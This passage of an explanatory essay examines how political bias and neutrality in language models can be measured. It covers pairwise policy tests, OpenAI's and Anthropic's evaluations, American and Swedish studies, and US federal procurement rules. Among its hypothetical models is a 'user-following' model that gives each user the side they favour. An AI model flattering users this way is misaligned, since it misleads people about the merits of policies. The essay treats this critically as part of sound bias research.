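- The order-following model picks whichever policy comes first.
- The user-following model picks whichever policy the user's side supports.
- The offsetting model always picks the left-wing policy on ten issues and the right-wing policy on the other ten.
- The mixed model adopts a left-wing or a right-wing ordering at random at the start of each conversation, then follows it.

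The table shows how often each model picks the left-wing policy in different parts of the data.

| Model | Left-wing policy first | Left-wing policy second | Left-wing user | Right-wing user | Each issue separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% on all 20 |
| Order-following | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% on all 20 |
| User-following | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% on all 20 |
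| Offsetting | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% on ten, 0% on ten |
| Mixed | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% on all 20 |

The researcher can identify three of the models by separating the results by order, user and issue, but the indifferent and mixed models still look identical. To tell them apart, the researcher can ask all 20 questions in one conversation. The mixed model will give 20 left-wing answers or 20 right-wing ones. The indifferent model will give about ten of each, and will give 20 on the same side only about once in 500,000 conversations.

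An indifferent model might still give one-sided answers in a shared conversation, because its earlier answers can influence later ones. The small-improvement test avoids this problem because the researcher can ask each question in a separate conversation. If the researcher makes the wealth tax slightly cheaper to run, the indifferent model should start to favour it over the income tax cut. The mixed model should keep choosing each policy half the time, since its right-wing ordering still puts the income tax cut first. A model that can't rank the two policies would also stay at 50%, so the researcher needs both tests.

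| Model | What identifies it | Senses of neutrality it meets |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | A small improvement tips the choice | Indifference, equal treatment, balance across issues |
| Order-following | Results differ by option order | Equal treatment, balance across issues |
| User-following | Results differ by user | Equal treatment, balance across issues |
| Offsetting | Results differ by issue | Balance across issues |
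| Mixed | Answers within a conversation all fall on one side | Equal treatment on average, balance across issues |

All five models meet the standard of balance across issues, which is all that the 50% figure shows. The offsetting model fails equal treatment because, on any single issue, it agrees with all of one side's users and none of the other's. The user-following model passes because left-wing and right-wing users both get the answer they want, although many people would call that a bias. None of the five abstains, because the prompt doesn't allow it.

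Stray and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of approval, assuming that people react to a one-sided choice as they do to a one-sided text. Conservatives gave an average of 0.74 to texts from their own side and 0.47 to texts from the other side, and liberals gave 0.75 and 0.48. Someone who gets each kind of answer half the time would give about 0.61 on average, below the 0.68 or 0.69 for two-sided texts. The user-following model would score higher than the two-sided texts, with about 0.74 from conservatives and 0.75 from liberals, because people would see only answers they agree with. It still wouldn't count as neutral on this definition, which requires both groups to rate the same response.

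### From a pattern to a claim

The next table lists what a researcher may conclude from each pattern of pairwise answers, provided the pattern is larger than sampling error would explain.

| Pattern | What a claim of bias may assert | What a claim of neutrality may assert | Range of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable and transitive, with a lean | The model ranks one side's policies on this list higher | Nothing about its ranking; it may still treat both sides' requests equally | These policies, in the orders, wordings and settings tested |
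| Stable and indifferent | Nothing about these pairs | The model ranks the two policies equally, if a small improvement tips the choice | The pairs that split evenly, one by one |
| Cyclic | A slant, if one side wins most left–right pairs, but no position on a scale | No claim of indifference; an even split between the sides shows only balance | The left–right pairs tested |
| Order-dependent | Users get whichever side they list first (or last) | Nothing, if the order decides the majority | One option order at a time |
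| Context-dependent | A lean in a named task or with a named kind of user | Indifference or balance in a named task or with a named kind of user | Only the contexts tested |
| Unranked | A slant in forced answers, if one side usually wins | The model has no ranking of these options, which differs from ranking them equally | Forced prompts and prompts that allow "it depends", reported separately |

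Claims of neutrality need much more evidence than claims of bias. If a model picks the wealth tax in 16 of 20 independent trials, a researcher can reject an even split for that prompt. Showing with 95% confidence that the true split is within five points of even takes about 385 trials, even if the observed split is exactly 50–50. No number of neutral contexts can prove that a model is neutral everywhere, because a single biased context would refute it. A study can therefore support a limited claim, such as "The model showed no lean larger than five points on these 20 issues, with either kind of user," but not the general claim that the model is neutral.

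The patterns can also occur together. A model might rank a carbon tax above school vouchers in every context, choose between a carbon tax and a wealth tax based on which is listed first, and have no ranking of abortion policies. The researcher should then make a separate claim about each group of pairs, because an overall score would describe none of them.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their models

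Both developers test written replies instead of pairwise choices. OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five prompts, ranging from emotionally charged liberal questions to emotionally charged conservative ones. GPT-5 graded each reply for the five forms of bias on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had the worst averages, 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

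OpenAI's standard is that a model's objectivity should not vary with the slant of the prompt. The user-following model would fail this standard, although it passes the equal-treatment one. OpenAI's own models did well on neutral questions but showed moderate bias on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones. The score doesn't distinguish left from right, so a model that amplifies left-wing anger and one that amplifies right-wing anger could both get 0.1. A model with a strong political ranking could score close to 0 if its answers never showed it.

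OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is little evidence of how often political responses are biased. If one response in 100 were political, up to 1% of the political responses could be biased.

Anthropic tests whether models treat opposing political views equally, using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposing perspectives, such as a persuasive essay for each party's healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two replies in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

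These scores measure how well a model serves users who ask for one side. They don't show which side the model favours when the user asks for neither, or which side gets the worse essay when treatment is unequal. The comparison is also imperfect because Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without them. Anthropic acknowledges that these instructions can make a considerable difference.

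Because a Claude model graded its own answers and its competitors', Anthropic checked the results with other graders. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar evaluation agreed with one another on 85%. High agreement shows that the two models apply the instructions in the same way, but they could still share a political lean. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

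Stray and colleagues criticise company tests, including one OpenAI published in 2026, as proprietary and opaque. The criticism doesn't fit Anthropic's test well, because Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions. They also complain that the companies don't ask people on each side what they think of the replies. This complaint is more serious, because an automated grader can't measure approval.

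### Default answers to American questions

In June 2026, The Washington Post tested a different kind of balance by asking six models political questions and sorting the answers by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases and only right-leaning ones in one case. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases. Arya, a chatbot that the platform Gab markets as conservative, gave one-sided left-leaning answers twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

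This is good evidence of a slant in how most of these models answer the Post's questions by default. It doesn't show that a ranking of policies produced the slant, or that the slant would appear with a different set of questions. The totals also don't show differences between issues. Grok 4.3 leaned left more often than right overall, but gave only right-leaning arguments on transgender rights.

Readers also perceive a slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes a study in which 10,007 Americans compared answers from 24 models on 30 topics, without knowing which model had written them. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, people perceived nearly every model's answer as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. A short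 instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, so the result applies to the models' default answers, not to everything they can write.

Stray and colleagues found a similar lean with a more demanding design. They took 200 questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and some strongly worded, and generated eight responses to each. Five were different models' default answers, and GPT-5.4 wrote the other three, one from each side's perspective and one that gave each side a paragraph. The 7,434 participants stated their own position on an issue before rating a response to it, so the researchers could compare ratings from people on opposite sides of that issue instead of from Democrats and Republicans.

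The next table compares results for five families of models. The three studies tested different versions, so small differences between columns mean little.

| Family | Even-handedness on paired prompts, 2025 | Answers with only left-leaning arguments, 2026 | Liberal approval minus conservative approval, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 89% | 80% | 0.12 |
| Claude | 94–95% | 43% | 0.06 |
| Gemini | 97% | 7% | 0.07 |
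| Grok | 96% | 40% | 0.01 |
| Llama | 66% | – | 0.10 |

Claude and Grok score well on equal treatment, yet they often gave only left-leaning arguments in the Post's test. Both can be true because a model can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still favour one side when the request leaves the choice open. Gemini almost always presented both sides in the Post's test, but liberals still liked its answers more than conservatives did in Stray and colleagues' study. Grok had the smallest approval gap, but was on the Pareto frontier for only 5% of the issues. Its average gap also doesn't show that its answers pleased liberals on abortion and conservatives on deportation.

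### The Swedish election study

A Swedish study seems to contradict the American results. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, had six models write essays, speeches, letters and other texts on 107 proposals before Sweden's 2026 election. The models returned content for 146,350 of the 148,302 texts requested. Another model rated each text from +2 (wholly for the proposal) to −2 (wholly against it) or classified it as a refusal. Chalmers University of Technology announced that the models' positions were usually in the middle of Swedish politics.

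Bruinsma and colleagues measured the average distance between each model's positions and those of Sweden's eight parties. The Social Democrats were numerically closest to all six models, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another after correction for multiple comparisons. The study supports some narrower conclusions better than it supports the conclusion that the models hold a position in the middle, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that they do.

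The distance measure also places a neutral model closer to parties with mild positions. Each party's answer counts as ±1 or ±2, never 0. A model that wrote balanced texts on every issue would score 0 throughout, so its distance from a party would equal the average strength of that party's answers. A party that always answered "completely agree" or "completely disagree" would be 2 points away, and one that used the milder answers half the time would be 1.5 points away. GPT wrote mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 issues, so its distances from the parties, which ranged from 1.52 to 1.78, may largely reflect how firmly each party answered.

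Some models could also look centrist because they support proposals from both sides. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although the first would extend legal gender reform and the second would undo it. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any proposal in the neutral condition. The prompts probably contributed to this, since one of the supposedly neutral examples was a request for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. A model that argues for whatever proposal is in the prompt would be about as far from left-wing parties as from right-wing ones, like the offsetting model.

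The average can also hide contradictions on a single issue. Grok argued both for and against a third legal gender, depending on the writing task. It wrote 12 texts mostly or wholly in favour, 37 mostly or wholly against and 25 neutral ones, and it refused three times. Its average score of −0.46 looks like mild opposition.

The comparison between models is more convincing, because all of them received the same prompts. Grok scored +1.92 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act and +1.22 on making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, where the others averaged −0.03. Grok was more conservative than the others both on a proposal to extend a reform and on one to repeal it, so a habit of agreeing with proposals can't explain the difference. The data therefore support the claim that Grok's texts on gender and migration lean to the right of the other models' when users make these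 kinds of request in Swedish without saying who they are.

University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that the most popular chatbots all tended to favour certain parties when asked whom to vote for in Denmark. This is compatible with the Swedish findings, because a model that writes balanced essays may still name a party when asked whom to vote for.

### Neutrality in US federal contracts

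In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate responses in favour of ideological dogmas, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as its example. Developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgements in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

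The second requirement depends on intent and disclosure, and pairwise answers can't show either. An unintended lean that a model picked up from its training text arguably doesn't violate the requirement. A model with perfectly balanced totals would violate it if the developer had secretly trained the model to take a left-wing position on taxes and a right-wing one on immigration. The order also lets vendors comply by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or evaluations.

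The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) tells agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable-use policy, documentation of the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased outputs. They may also ask for the results of bias evaluations. The document mentions pairs of political prompts as one possible evaluation method but sets no passing score. Hickok (2026) objects that the document lets vendors evaluate themselves. This matters because a vendor can choose the sense of neutrality in which its model does best.

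The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, has since adopted different wording for its own contracts. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the new clause has mostly dropped the term "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must instead make reasonable efforts to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity in factual answers, and must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias. The government may test models for bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses.

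The clause took effect on October 19, 2026. It covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The word "unsolicited" limits what pairwise answers can show here, because a tester who tells a model to choose between a carbon tax and a wealth tax has solicited its choice. An argument for a carbon tax would be unsolicited if the model added it when an official asked for a summary of a transport budget.

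### Is full neutrality impossible?

Bruinsma and colleagues cite a 2025 position paper by Fisher and colleagues for the view that neutrality has competing, sometimes incompatible meanings, and that a complete absence of political judgement is neither feasible nor necessarily desirable. For example, if a user asks whether the country should adopt school vouchers, a model that answers yes or no takes a side. A model that refuses is neutral in the sense of abstaining, but OpenAI counts a refusal without a valid reason as bias. Giving each side a paragraph is a judgement that both deserve one, and people may reject it. One participant in Stray and colleagues' study complained about a two-sided reply, writing that there "are not two sides of this coin".

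Developers also have to decide which questions call for two sides, because treating every question as open is itself a political position. In the Washington Post's test, Gemini was the only model that offered an argument for using the US military to conquer new territory. If neutrality means balance, that made Gemini more neutral than the other models, but many people would say the question doesn't deserve a balanced answer. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights.

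The argument refutes the claim that a model can be neutral in every sense and in everyone's eyes. It doesn't follow that all models are equally biased, or that measuring bias is pointless. Fisher and colleagues propose ways to approximate neutrality, and once a researcher has chosen a standard, models differ in how close they come to it. The approval gap was 0.12 for GPT-5.4's default answers and 0.01 for its two-sided texts. On each of the 20 issues, at least one response scored above 0.60 with both groups. This includes abortion, the issue on which conservatives' approval fell most when they saw the other side's case alongside their own.

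A critic could object that the choice of standard is itself political. Stray and colleagues give the two sides of an issue equal weight, even if one has far more supporters, though they note that their method also works if each side is weighted by its size. Judging answers by approval could also favor pleasant answers over accurate ones. Stray and colleagues limit this risk by asking about values instead of facts. They also suggest that the need to satisfy opponents will discourage false claims, but they haven't tested this. These objections affect which standard a developer or government should adopt, but anyone can still check whether a model meets its developer's published standard.
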